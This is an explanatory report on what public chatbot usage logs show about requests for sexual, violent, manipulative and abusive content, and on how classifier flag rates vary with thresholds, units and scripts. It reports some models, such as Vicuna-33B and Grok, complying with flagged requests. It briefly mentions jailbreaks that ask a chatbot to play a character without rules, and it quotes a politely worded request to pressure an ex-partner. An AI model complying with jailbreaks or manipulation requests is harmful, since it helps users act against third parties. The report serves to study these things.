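# What chatbot usage logs show about user demand for sexual, violent, manipulative and abusive interactions

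## What are chatbot usage logs, and what counts as a harmful request?

A chatbot usage log is a stored record of real conversations between people and a chatbot. It contains what the person typed, what the chatbot replied and, usually, the time and the model used. Any company that runs a chatbot can keep these logs, and since 2023 outside researchers have been able to study some of them. The logs are now the best evidence of what people ask for when nobody has set them a task. Most requests are ordinary, but some users want erotica or gore, some want help manipulating another person, and some swear at the chatbot. Published estimates of the share of traffic that falls into these categories range from well under one percent to more than a third.

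A range that wide is useless to a reader who does not know whose conversations the researchers had and what exactly they counted.

### Where the logs come from

Some logs are public because researchers offered free chatbot access in exchange for them. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues let people use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models without an account if they agreed to have their chats collected and published. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran a website where visitors could talk with one of 25 models or compare two side by side, and obtained consent through the site's terms of use. Each team released about a million conversations, which outsiders can download and search.

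Other conversations are public because users put them online themselves. ChatGPT, Claude and similar services let users publish a chat at a web address. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for such addresses and released a dataset of 142,808 conversations from five services.

Volunteers and paid participants sometimes donate their whole chat history to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT records under European data-protection law and hand them over. Only the research team can read these records. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses similar donations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

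Chatbot companies hold the full logs and publish summaries of them. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated pipeline to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard quotes the team's assurance that none of its members saw what users wrote. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, likewise had AI models summarise millions of chats so that no human reviewer had to read them. Outsiders see the resulting percentages but have to trust that the conversations were sorted correctly.

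Companion services are products built for ongoing personal, romantic or role-play conversation with a character; Character.AI and Replika are two well-known ones. Detailed logs of such use are normally visible only to the companies, as Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, and outsiders make do with fragments:

- Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, worked from histories that adult users of both services had donated.
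- The researchers behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) gave Character.AI users a browser extension that let them black out passages before donating.
- *AICompanionBench* (2026) rests on Replika screenshots that users had posted on the forum site Reddit.
- Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, scraped 5.8 million public character descriptions from Character.AI, with a count of the messages each character had exchanged. Those data show which characters people build and visit, and nothing of what they say to them.

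Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, give good reason to think that no one of these sources can stand in for the rest. They trained a program to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's words with telltale markers removed. The datasets included WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat. The program was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance. In a further test, they took subsets with the same mix of topics and tasks from three pairs of datasets, and the program could still tell the two datasets in each pair apart at least 75 percent of the time. Further argument is therefore needed before applying a percentage from WildChat to chatbot users in general.

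### Four categories

A *sexual* request is a request for content meant to arouse, for example, "Write a love scene for my two vampires, and don't fade to black." OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the classifier that most of the public studies use, excludes sex education and wellness from its definition, so a question about contraception does not count.

A request is *violent* if the user asks for a depiction of death, violence or injury, or for help causing them. An example is "Describe a sword fight in which the older brother loses a hand."

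A *manipulative* request is one for help influencing another person through guilt, pressure or deceit, such as "Write a text that will make my sister feel bad enough to lend me her car." *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) takes its labels for more serious versions from research on coercive control and social influence. The labels include emotional manipulation, isolating someone from others, "financial grooming" (winning a person's affection to get their money) and deception about one's identity.

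*Abusive* language insults, threatens or degrades someone. The category covers both using such language and asking for it. "You are the stupidest program I have ever used" is a mild example. OpenAI splits this category into harassment, which can target anyone, and hate, which is based on traits such as race, religion or disability.

The categories overlap. A romance with a mafia boss, for example, can be both sexual and violent. Zheng and colleagues therefore let one conversation count in several categories, so the category figures can't be added to get the total.

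OpenAI's classifier also has no category for manipulation. The closest of its thirteen categories is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts, but some manipulation is legal, such as making a sister feel guilty. A researcher who runs the classifier over a million conversations will get figures for sexual content and violence but none for manipulation, even if the log contains a lot of it.

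### One flag, three situations

A playwright might ask a chatbot to write "You are pathetic and nobody will ever want you" for a villain. A man might ask for the same sentence, or something more cutting, to send to his former wife. A frustrated user might type it to the chatbot itself.

The playwright is asking for content, while the former husband is asking for help to act against a third person. Only his request puts someone outside the conversation at risk. The frustrated user is being hostile to the chatbot and isn't asking for anything. Yet all three messages can set off the same flag, because OpenAI defines harassment as harassing language "towards any target".

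Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, compared the harassment and hate flags in LMSYS-Chat-1M with a list of word patterns meant to catch hostility toward the assistant, such as second-person insults. They labelled 223 messages that the classifier had flagged but the pattern list did not match. Only 8.1 percent were aimed at the chatbot. Most of the rest were requests for toxic text, such as racist jokes. The harassment flag therefore mostly measures something other than how rudely people treat chatbots.

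A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its content rules. Zeng and colleagues class it as coercion of the model, alongside false claims of authority. A jailbreak may contain no offensive words, which leaves a content classifier nothing to detect. One person may use a jailbreak to get a sex scene and another to get instructions for hurting someone, so the jailbreak alone is not enough to classify the request.

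Role-play is even harder to classify. If a user playing a warlord threatens a prisoner played by the chatbot, the messages contain second-person threats, but the user is telling a story. Zeng and colleagues instructed their language-model judge to treat fiction and role-play as false alarms when looking for real hostility. Nguyen and colleagues, who were studying users' sincere feelings toward their companions, removed 41 of 155 donated transcripts because they contained only role-played stories. Both choices seem right for their purposes, but they mean that the same chat can be counted in one study and excluded from another.

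### Why demand is not harm

Researchers call flagged material "toxic" or "unsafe", but a flagged message did not necessarily harm anyone. If an adult asks for an erotic story to read alone, or a novelist asks for a murder scene for a novel, a classifier is correct to flag the text as sexual or violent, though quite possibly nobody was hurt. OpenAI's own worked example of a flagged item is a single frame from a war film. Fiction is also a common use of chatbots, appearing in more than a third of the English WildChat conversations that Gupta and colleagues examined.

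A harmful request can be politely worded, as this one is: "Could you draft three friendly messages to my ex for this week, each a bit warmer, so that by Friday she feels she owes me a call? She has asked for space, so keep it light." It contains no insult or threat, and a content classifier may well pass it, but of the requests in the last two paragraphs it is the most likely to make someone's life worse. *HRGuard* (2026), which concerns a filter for requests of this type, includes a similarly polite test dialogue in which the user has met someone through a support group and wants to move delicately from emotional closeness to asking for material help. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a different kind of harmful request, in which the user says please and thank you while asking for a ranking of races by IQ.

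A fictional frame does not prove that a request is harmless, since a person with bad intentions could also say "it's only fiction." Some jailbreaks ask the chatbot to play a character without rules, and a story can be used to obtain real instructions. Some content also cannot be defended as private adult reading, above all sexual material involving minors, for which OpenAI keeps a separate category. Even so, the number of flagged requests does not measure harm, because it includes requests from novelists and readers of erotica.

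Harm can also build up in conversations where no single message is objectionable. Nguyen and colleagues label how a user relies on a companion separately from any bad consequences that appear in the transcript, so that they can measure how often the two occur together. But a transcript ends with the chat, so it doesn't show whether the man sent the three messages or how his former partner took them.

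### From scores to percentages

A moderation classifier is a program that scores a message for categories such as sexual, violent or harassing content. Its developers train it on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a mixture of real data with identities removed, expert labelling and synthetic text. For each input, the program returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for every category, plus one overall flag.

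OpenAI calibrates the score to reflect how likely the content is to match the category, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. A violence score of 0.9 means that the text very probably depicts violence, but that violence could be anything from a fistfight to a massacre.

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. The frame from the war film was flagged for violence, where it scored 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scored 0.38. A threshold of 0.3 would have produced both flags. Researchers who set their own thresholds often choose much lower ones. Zhao and colleagues used 0.1 with Detoxify, a second classifier that they ran alongside OpenAI's. Lin and colleagues wanted human readers to see nearly everything suspicious, so they discarded only messages that scored below about 0.04 on another tool, Perspective.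 They estimated that this lost one toxic message in 48.

Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and never reduces it, but usually reduces precision. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also keeps upgrading the model behind the tool, so flags from 2023 and 2026 come from different versions.

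That leaves the question of what to divide by. A *user turn* is one message from the user, and a conversation contains one or more of them. The *flagged share* is the percentage of turns, of conversations or of users that a classifier marks. Suppose a small service has five users in a week. Four of them hold one conversation each, five turns long. The fifth, Ana, holds six conversations of the same length. Together they produce 50 user turns in 10 conversations. The classifier flags five turns, all of them Ana's, spread over four of her conversations. The flagged share is then:

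- 10 percent of user turns (5 of 50)
- 40 percent of conversations (4 of 10)
- 20 percent of users (1 of 5)

All three figures are correct. If Ana's five flagged messages had all been in one conversation, the share of conversations flagged would have been 10 percent instead of 40. If she had not used the chatbot that week, every figure would have been zero. Ana is a power user, one of the few people who produce a large part of the conversations in a log.

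The share of conversations with a flag also depends on how long the conversations are. If every turn had the same independent chance *p* of a flag, a conversation of *n* turns would contain at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 2 percent, that is 4 percent for two turns and 11 percent for six. Average lengths in real logs differ by about this much, from roughly 2.5 turns in WildChat to 6 in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected. Flagged turns tend to bunch together, as Ana's do, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The share also depends on which messages are counted. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if the classifier flags any message in it, including the chatbot's, and according to OpenAI even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

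Calculating the share of users with flagged messages requires telling users apart. WildChat had no accounts, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of users from internet addresses, which sometimes changed mid-conversation and which a household or office may share. The length of the record matters even more, because a single flagged message permanently counts someone as a flagged user. Karnam and colleagues report that their donors had been active for 714 days on average, compared with 2.2 days for users in an expanded release of WildChat. Even if both groups had identical habits, far more of the donors would have had at least one flagged message.

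## How much of the traffic in public datasets is flagged, and for what?

OpenAI's classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the one million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 5.4 percent. In other public datasets, the flagged share ranges from about 3 percent to about a third. Much of that variation depends on which tool did the flagging and what unit was counted, and some comes from scripts.

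### LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat

Zheng and colleagues collected their conversations between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. Their website was free, required no registration, and regularly published rankings of the models to keep visitors interested, so many people came to test chatbots. Zeng and colleagues describe the chats as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

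The flagged conversations break down as follows:

- sexual: 33,968 (3.4 percent of all conversations)
- harassment: 21,167 (2.1 percent)
- violence: 9,499 (0.9 percent)
- hate: 3,591 (0.4 percent)
- self-harm: 863 (0.1 percent)

The categories overlap. Sexual content appears in 62 percent of the flagged conversations and violence in 17 percent.

Flagged requests were far more common with some models than with others. Users sent a flagged message in 23 percent of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an openly available model, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4 and 3 percent for Vicuna-13B, which handled almost half of the traffic. Vicuna-33B had only 3 percent of the conversations in the log but at least 13 percent of the flagged ones. It also seems to have complied with most of these requests, since 7,083 of its conversations contain a flagged user message and 6,721 contain a flagged reply. Llama-2-13B-chat,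 a more cautious model with about the same traffic, had 831 conversations with a flagged user message and only 53 with a flagged reply.

People who wanted erotica may have discovered that Vicuna-33B would write it and stayed. A few very heavy users, or a script, could also produce the same numbers. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts in the log and suspect that scripts submitted them in bulk. Whatever the cause, the 5.4 percent is an average over very uneven traffic, and the same website could easily have produced a different figure with a different set of models.

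That figure is probably also too low. Zheng and colleagues read a sample of conversations and found many potentially harmful ones that the classifier had passed. ToxicChat gives an idea of how many it missed. Lin and colleagues sampled messages sent in April 2023 to the Vicuna demo, one of the sources of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and kept only opening messages in English. An automatic filter set aside the messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the remaining 5,634 of the 10,166 by hand. They judged 7.18 percent of the whole set toxic, compared with 7.22 percent of a trial batch of 720 messages that they labelled without the filter.

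Lin and colleagues then tested OpenAI's classifier on half of the set. Its precision was 84.3 percent, but its recall was 11.7 percent, so it missed almost nine toxic messages in ten. From those two numbers one can work out what flagged share the classifier alone would have produced:

7.18 percent × 0.117 ÷ 0.843 ≈ 1.0 percent

The human readers found about seven times as many toxic messages as OpenAI's tool did. Some of the gap comes from jailbreaks, which the readers counted as toxic, but these made up only 1.78 percent of the messages. Without them, the human figure would still be above 5 percent. A small model that Lin and colleagues trained on the other half of the set caught 69 percent of the toxic messages with a precision of 76 percent, so automated detection was possible. OpenAI has since replaced the version they tested, but most of the published flagged shares from 2023 and 2024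 come from that generation of the tool and are better treated as minimums than as estimates.

ToxicChat's annotators recorded only whether a message was toxic and whether it was a jailbreak, so the dataset cannot show which categories the classifier missed most.

### WildChat's first million conversations

The first large WildChat release, which Zhao and colleagues collected between April 2023 and May 2024, contains more than 2.5 million turns. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05 percent of the user turns, and Detoxify flagged 8.12 percent. At least one of them flagged 10.46 percent, which means that fewer than 4 percent were flagged by both.

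Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's classifier on the user turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it flagged 3.08 percent of them, according to Yan and colleagues. WildChat's rate is about twice as high. This is the cleanest comparison between the two logs because the classifier and the unit are the same. The difference is most likely due to who used WildChat. Gupta and colleagues warn that its users are not a representative sample of ChatGPT users and suggest that some may have come to push the model's limits with explicit or prohibited requests.

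Most of the user turns that the classifier flagged in WildChat were sexual, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures for their share. In the text, sexual content accounts for 88.51 percent of flagged user turns. In an appendix table, the classifier marks 5.93 percent of all user turns as sexual, which would be 98 percent of flagged turns if it flagged 6.05 percent of turns for any reason.

In April and May 2023, the classifier flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of user messages. After June, the share of flagged replies dropped sharply and fell below the share of flagged user messages. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to OpenAI's update to its models in June. Over the whole period, the classifier flagged 5.18 percent of replies.

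Flagged replies can become less common without any fall in demand, because a company can make its model refuse more often while people go on asking for the same things. Any figure that counts both sides of a conversation, including the 5.4 percent for LMSYS-Chat-1M, therefore reflects both what people asked for and how often the models complied.

The number of flagged turns is also a poor measure of how many people were involved. Many of the WildChat prompts meant to evade the chatbot's rules were copies of texts that circulated online, and relatively few users sent them.

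### The larger WildChat release and its scripts

The WildChat team kept the service running and later published a much larger collection, WildChat-4.8M. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that it covers April 9, 2023 to July 31, 2025. Most researchers use the open version, which leaves out every conversation flagged as toxic. Yan and colleagues count 3.20 million conversations in the open version, while Karnam and colleagues count nearly 4.7 million in the full collection. The difference suggests that the filter removed about 1.5 million, or roughly 32 percent of the full collection.

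That is by far the highest flagged share for any of these datasets, and it does not show that a third of what people say to chatbots is toxic.

This figure is higher partly because it is a share of conversations, while the earlier WildChat figures are shares of user turns. If each user turn independently had a 10.46 percent chance of being flagged by at least one of the two classifiers, a conversation of 2.5 turns would have a 24 percent chance of containing a flagged turn. The share of flagged conversations is lower when flagged turns cluster in the same conversations and higher when flagged chatbot replies also count. So the higher figure does not necessarily mean that users became much more interested in toxic content.

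Automated traffic makes the share even harder to interpret. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked for conversations whose first 500 characters were identical to those of at least 99 others. These conversations make up 39 percent of the 3.20 million in the non-toxic release, and the ten most common templates account for more than 15 percent. The largest, with 200,698 copies, is a prompt for the model to play a character in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. Another, with 145,547 copies, is for turning ideas into instructions for the image generator Midjourney. Others are for checking whether a text is a job advertisement or picking out names and concepts in financial documents. Most of the common templates arrive in intense bursts after September 2024. They appear to come from programs that used the free service as a back end.

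Hicke and Tomlinson's 39 percent applies only to the conversations that passed the toxicity filter. The automated share of the roughly 1.5 million others is unknown. Removing the templates from the non-toxic part leaves about 1.95 million conversations. If people produced all of the toxic conversations, the toxic share of human traffic would be about 43 percent. If scripts produced four out of five of them, it would be about 13 percent. Neither assumption is absurd, since a single role-play bot in a busy group chat could generate a huge number of flagged conversations.

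Counting users doesn't help either. Karnam and colleagues count more than 2.6 million users in the full WildChat collection, nearly 95 percent of whom have a single conversation. But WildChat identifies users by IP address, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of addresses jumped at the same time as the number of conversations. Many of the one-conversation users may therefore be scripts that kept changing address.

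Once boilerplate prompts and duplicates are removed, the conversations in the later WildChat release appear fairly similar to the earlier ones. The program that Suh and Chang trained to tell the two releases apart was right only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, the lowest accuracy for any of the related pairs they tried. This is weak evidence that WildChat's users did not change very much, and it suggests that the first release is still the better guide to what they asked for.

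The filter also makes flagged content look rarer in the open version than it was in the full data. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model label the topic of each conversation from before September 2024, and pornographic content came to well under 1 percent in all their groups of users. The figure is low mainly because the flagged conversations had been removed, though some erotic stories may also have been labeled as creative writing, one of the largest topics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* draws 37,845 conversations from the same release, so it is missing the flagged conversations too.

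### Conversations that people chose to publish

ShareChat and a newer collection, sharetrawl, contain only chats that users put online themselves. This avoids a problem with WildChat, whose users knew that researchers would see what they wrote. But it introduces selection bias, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, because people tend to publish conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

ShareChat's conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9 percent of the user turns, less than half of WildChat's 6.05 percent and close to LMSYS-Chat-1M's 3.08 percent. Detoxify flagged 4.1 percent at the same low threshold that Zhao and colleagues used.

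Perplexity, an AI search service, had the lowest share of conversations in which either the user or the chatbot was flagged, at 3.0 percent with OpenAI's classifier and 3.9 percent with Detoxify. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had the highest, at 11.0 and 12.9 percent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude fell in between, though Claude's figures are based on only 946 conversations.

User messages were flagged at similar rates on Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI's classifier flagged a user message in 7.1 percent of Grok conversations, slightly less than for ChatGPT (7.5 percent) or Gemini (7.9 percent). With Detoxify, the rate for user messages was slightly higher for Grok (11.0 percent) than for ChatGPT (10.7 percent). Grok's replies were flagged more often than those of the other two. OpenAI's classifier flagged at least one reply in 8.1 percent of Grok conversations, compared with 6.0 percent for ChatGPT and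 6.3 percent for Gemini. These figures suggest that demand was much the same on the three services and that Grok was somewhat more likely to meet it.

Perplexity users sent fewer flagged messages on every measure, including the share of single turns flagged (1.3 percent with OpenAI's classifier), so short conversations cannot fully explain the difference. Nearly two-thirds of Perplexity requests are searches for information, and people are unlikely to go to a search service for a love scene.

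*sharetrawl* (2026) extends ShareChat to September 2026 and to nine services. Its maintainers find published links through web archives, code repositories and forums, and update the collection weekly. In September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations, 31 percent of them from ShareChat's list of addresses, so the two datasets are not independent.

The maintainers used language models instead of a moderation classifier. A cheaper model reads each conversation first and sends any that might be harmful to a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scores it from 0 to 100. A conversation is flagged if it scores 50 or more. Of the 243,997 conversations scored, 14,998 (6.15 percent) were flagged. To check the first model, the maintainers sent 2,000 of the conversations it had rejected to Claude, which flagged one. This suggests that the first model misses little of what Claude would flag,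 but no human has checked the labels, so Claude's accuracy is unknown.

Grok has the highest rate here too, at 10.4 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for ChatGPT and 2.3 percent for Perplexity. It accounts for a third of the conversations and more than half of the flagged ones. Without Grok, the overall share would be 4.1 percent instead of 6.15 percent. The maintainers note that the mix of services depends on which links they can find, so there is no particular reason to think the total represents chatbot use in 2026.

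### The figures side by side

| Dataset | Period | Size | Who or what flagged | Share of what | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Apr–Aug 2023 | 1 million conversations | OpenAI classifier | conversations, either side | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Apr–Aug 2023 | 1 million conversations | OpenAI classifier | user turns | 3.08% |
| ToxicChat | Apr 2023 | 10,166 messages | human readers, after a filter | opening user messages | 7.18% |
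| WildChat | Apr 2023–May 2024 | 1 million conversations | OpenAI classifier | user turns | 6.05% |
| WildChat | Apr 2023–May 2024 | 1 million conversations | Detoxify | user turns | 8.12% |
| WildChat | Apr 2023–May 2024 | 1 million conversations | either classifier | user turns | 10.46% |
| ShareChat | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | 142,808 conversations | OpenAI classifier | user turns | 2.9% |
| ShareChat | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | 142,808 conversations | OpenAI classifier | conversations, either side | 9.4% |
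| WildChat-4.8M | Apr 2023–Jul 2025 | about 4.7 million conversations, many automated | the dataset's toxicity filter | conversations | about 32% |
| *sharetrawl* | 2022–Sep 2026 | 243,997 scored conversations | language models | conversations, either side | 6.15% |

The rows for LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat show that the comparison depends on whether user turns or conversations are counted. OpenAI's classifier flagged a slightly smaller share of user turns in ShareChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but nearly twice the share of conversations. This is probably because ShareChat's conversations are longer, averaging 4.6 turns compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Anyone who saw only the conversation figures would think that ShareChat's published chats were more toxic.

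The rows that apply OpenAI's classifier to user turns are the most useful for comparing demand. They range from 2.9 to 6.05 percent, a much narrower spread than in the whole table. Given ToxicChat's result, the true shares are probably higher in all three logs, but multiplying them by seven would not be justified because that factor comes from one month on one website.

The datasets differ more in what the flagged material contains. Sexual content is by far the most common category in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In *sharetrawl*, the most common label is misinformation (12,564 conversations), followed by deception (6,807) and defamation (4,057). Hate and harassment, which share a label, account for 2,424 conversations, and sexual content for 1,921, or 0.8 percent of those scored.

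A large part of this difference comes from the list of labels. OpenAI's classifier has no category for misinformation or defamation, so it could not have found either in the older logs, however common they were. The language models behind *sharetrawl* also read whole conversations, so they can label a conversation for a false claim in the chatbot's reply that has little to do with what the user wanted. But the list of labels cannot explain why sexual content makes up 3.4 percent of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and only 0.8 percent in *sharetrawl*. People may be reluctant to publish their erotica at a public address. Claude may also give a low harm score to an explicit story that a moderation classifier would flag as sexual. The two older logs are better evidence of how common sexual content is in private use, despite their unusual users.

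In the datasets that count conversations, few are flagged for violence, with 0.9 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.2 percent in *sharetrawl*. Hate alone accounts for 0.4 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and hate and harassment together account for only about 1 percent in *sharetrawl*. In WildChat, if the figure in the text is right, only about one in nine flagged user turns lacks a sexual flag, so few can be flagged for violence or hate alone.

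## What do people ask for when they ask for sexual or romantic content?

Most requests for sexually explicit material in WildChat are for fiction. Gupta and colleagues sorted the 573,453 English conversations in its first release and found that the user sought explicit material in 57,724 of them, or 10 percent. In 52,231 of those, about nine in ten, the user wanted fiction, such as an original story, a script, fan fiction or a role-play scene. Explicit conversations with no fictional element make up about 1 percent of the English conversations.

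### How the fiction study counted

Gupta and colleagues first excluded conversations that contained words such as "python", "linux" or "cover letter", because these conversations were unlikely to involve fiction. They then used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to classify the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation by whether the user was asking for fiction, whether the request was for fan fiction (stories that borrow characters or settings from existing works) and whether the user was trying to get erotic content.

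That last label measures demand better than most because the model was instructed to assign it based on what the user wanted. Heavy innuendo counted, and so did requests that ChatGPT refused. But the label would have missed a romance that became explicit only in the tenth message.

To check the labels, the three researchers read 300 randomly chosen conversations themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they agreed with one another at 0.90 on fiction and 0.80 on explicit content. Against their joint verdicts, the model's fiction label had a precision of 97 percent and a recall of 94 percent. The explicit label did worse, with 84 percent precision and 69 percent recall, so it missed more conversations than it wrongly included. One can correct the total for both errors:

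57,724 × 0.84 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 70,000

That would be about 12 percent of the English conversations instead of 10. The correction is rough because a random sample of 300 probably includes only thirty or forty explicit conversations.

Fiction as a whole accounted for 195,271 conversations, or 34 percent. Of these, 49 percent were fan fiction and 27 percent were explicit, and many were both. Fiction also made up 71 percent of the English conversations that moderation classifiers labeled "toxic" in WildChat. About 35 percent of fiction conversations have that label, compared with 7 percent of all others.

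The definition of fiction was very broad, though, and included anything imaginative, speculative or "not grounded in real-world facts". It covers a novelist drafting a love scene and probably also a man who talks to a chatbot girlfriend as himself every evening. The nine-in-ten figure therefore shows that explicit requests nearly always involve an invented situation, but not whether users think of it as a story. The definition would also cover fiction about real people, such as an erotic story about a colleague, who might well object to it.

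### A few people and thousands of stories

Very few people produced most of this fiction. Gupta and colleagues estimated that there were 10,082 fiction users, after merging IP addresses in the same region that had sent very similar prompts. Two percent of them, about 200 people, made more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations, an average of more than 750 each.

When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34 percent to 7.1 percent. The higher figure describes the service's traffic, but the lower one is a much better guide to what a typical visitor wanted. They made this calculation only for fiction. The explicit share would probably fall too, since most explicit conversations are fiction, but how far depends on whether the heaviest users were the ones asking for erotica.

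One of the two main habits among heavy users is asking for the same story for months. Gupta and colleagues call these users "infinite story demanders". The most prolific fiction user in the log wrote fan fiction about *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 video game, and began nearly the same scene thousands of times. A character unexpectedly goes into labour, her friends look for a phone, and the prompt often breaks off mid-sentence for ChatGPT to complete. Characters from the game appear in 11.5 percent of all fiction conversations. When only one conversation per user is counted, the game ranks far lower, and *Game of Thrones* and Pokémon move up.

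Others, the "story cyclers", work on one story for a while and then switch to another. One of them had more than 900 conversations over eleven months and asked for dozens of versions of a story about a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. Small details changed each time, such as her scarf being magical in some versions. Between versions, the user requested a poem about blue skies, fan fiction based on a Korean drama and a fake news article about a milkshake that poisons people. One prompt for the time-travel story is 182 words long, while the median opening prompt for fiction is 103.

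Gupta and colleagues measured repetition by grouping near-identical opening prompts. A user whose 100 fiction conversations fall into 15 groups has a repetition rate of 1 − 15/100, or 85 percent. The rate averaged 42 percent for users with at least two fiction conversations, 69 percent for the top 2 percent of those users (88 people), and 85 percent for the ten most prolific.

Gupta and colleagues think that many users simply enjoy seeing the same story come out differently, though those rates may be a sign of obsession in some cases. They also describe "re-rolling", a gaming term for starting again until the result is good. The *Doki Doki* user would restart the scene many times, then paste part of one reply into the next prompt and continue from there, presumably because they finally had a version they liked. Someone who needs twenty attempts to get one satisfying scene leaves twenty conversations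 in the log, so some of the apparent demand comes from users retrying after replies they didn't like.

Neither of these users was mainly looking for erotica. But Gupta and colleagues argue that erotica and fan fiction suit chatbots for the same reasons. Readers of both often want something predictable, with a particular pair of characters and a particular mood, and care less about the prose. They can search for these by tag on fan fiction sites, but a chatbot lets them request the exact combination. One user asked for a scene in which two characters from the game *Persona 4* turn out to be evil and have new outfits. The user wanted the woman to be sadistic and manipulative, the man to be violent and power-hungry, and both to be romantic and extremely overprotective towards each other.

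### Role-play on open-weight models

Traffic on OpenRouter, a large commercial service, suggests that demand for role-play extends well beyond a few hundred people on one free website, though it is hard to say how much of it is sexual. OpenRouter gives customers access to more than 300 models through a single account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Role-play made up about 52 percent of the tokens on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed by programming at 15 to 20 percent.

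Fewer than half the users of these models may be role-playing, because long chats use a disproportionate number of tokens. A chat application usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, the model is processing about 15,000 tokens by the fiftieth exchange, and the whole chat has used about 380,000. Fifty unrelated questions of the same length would have used 15,000 in total. Programming requests are long as well, so the comparison between role-play and programming may be fair, but token counts will overstate how common both are relative to quick factual questions.

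"Role-play" is also a mixed category. Aubakirova and colleagues did not see the conversations and built the category from a Google text classifier's labels for role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue. Across all models, nearly 60 percent of role-play tokens were labeled as games, 15.6 percent as resources for writers and 15.4 percent as adult content. If open-weight models had the same mix, adult content would account for about 8 percent of their tokens (0.52 × 0.154).

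The true share is probably higher, because the classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In role-play, that text often describes the character, so a scene that becomes sexual later can easily be classified under games. The labels start in May 2025 and cover only about 0.25 percent of prompts, all from customers who agreed to the analysis in return for a discount.

People who want role-play choose models that suit it. Aubakirova and colleagues note that open-weight models often have fewer content filters. Role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of the traffic on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On Anthropic's models, programming and technology made up over 80 percent, and role-play was a very small share. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so their role-play would be roughly a sixth of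 all tokens on the service. Proprietary models still had 42 percent of the role-play traffic, down from about 70 percent in May.

### What the characters on Character.AI are like

The characters on a companion service give some idea of what users want from role-play. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million Character.AI descriptions and analysed 2,468 closely. These covered the 1,468 most popular characters in English, by number of messages or "likes", and a random sample of 1,000. The median popular character had exchanged almost 29 million messages with users, and the median random one about 800.

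| Feature of the description | Most popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

The label "intimate" here covers husbands and girlfriends, but also a secret crush or a character whose creator calls them "flirty". Few of the descriptions are openly sexual, and Kieserman and colleagues found that the violent ones were not especially graphic.

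The character usually has power over the user. He might be the user's boss, a celebrity the user admires, or a school bully who has to do a project with the user. Of the popular descriptions that mention gender, 87 percent include a man. This fits poorly with the common picture of companion services as a source of compliant girlfriends.

Violence, too, mostly comes from the character and is directed at the user. Sometimes it is part of the character's job, as with a mafia boss who is gentle only at home. In other descriptions it is part of the relationship. In one, a short-tempered partner shouts at the user and slaps them. In another, the character is abusive and doesn't love the user, who has found a way to change his mind. The abuse in that story is an obstacle on the way to a happy ending, a plot that Kieserman and colleagues also connect with romance novels.

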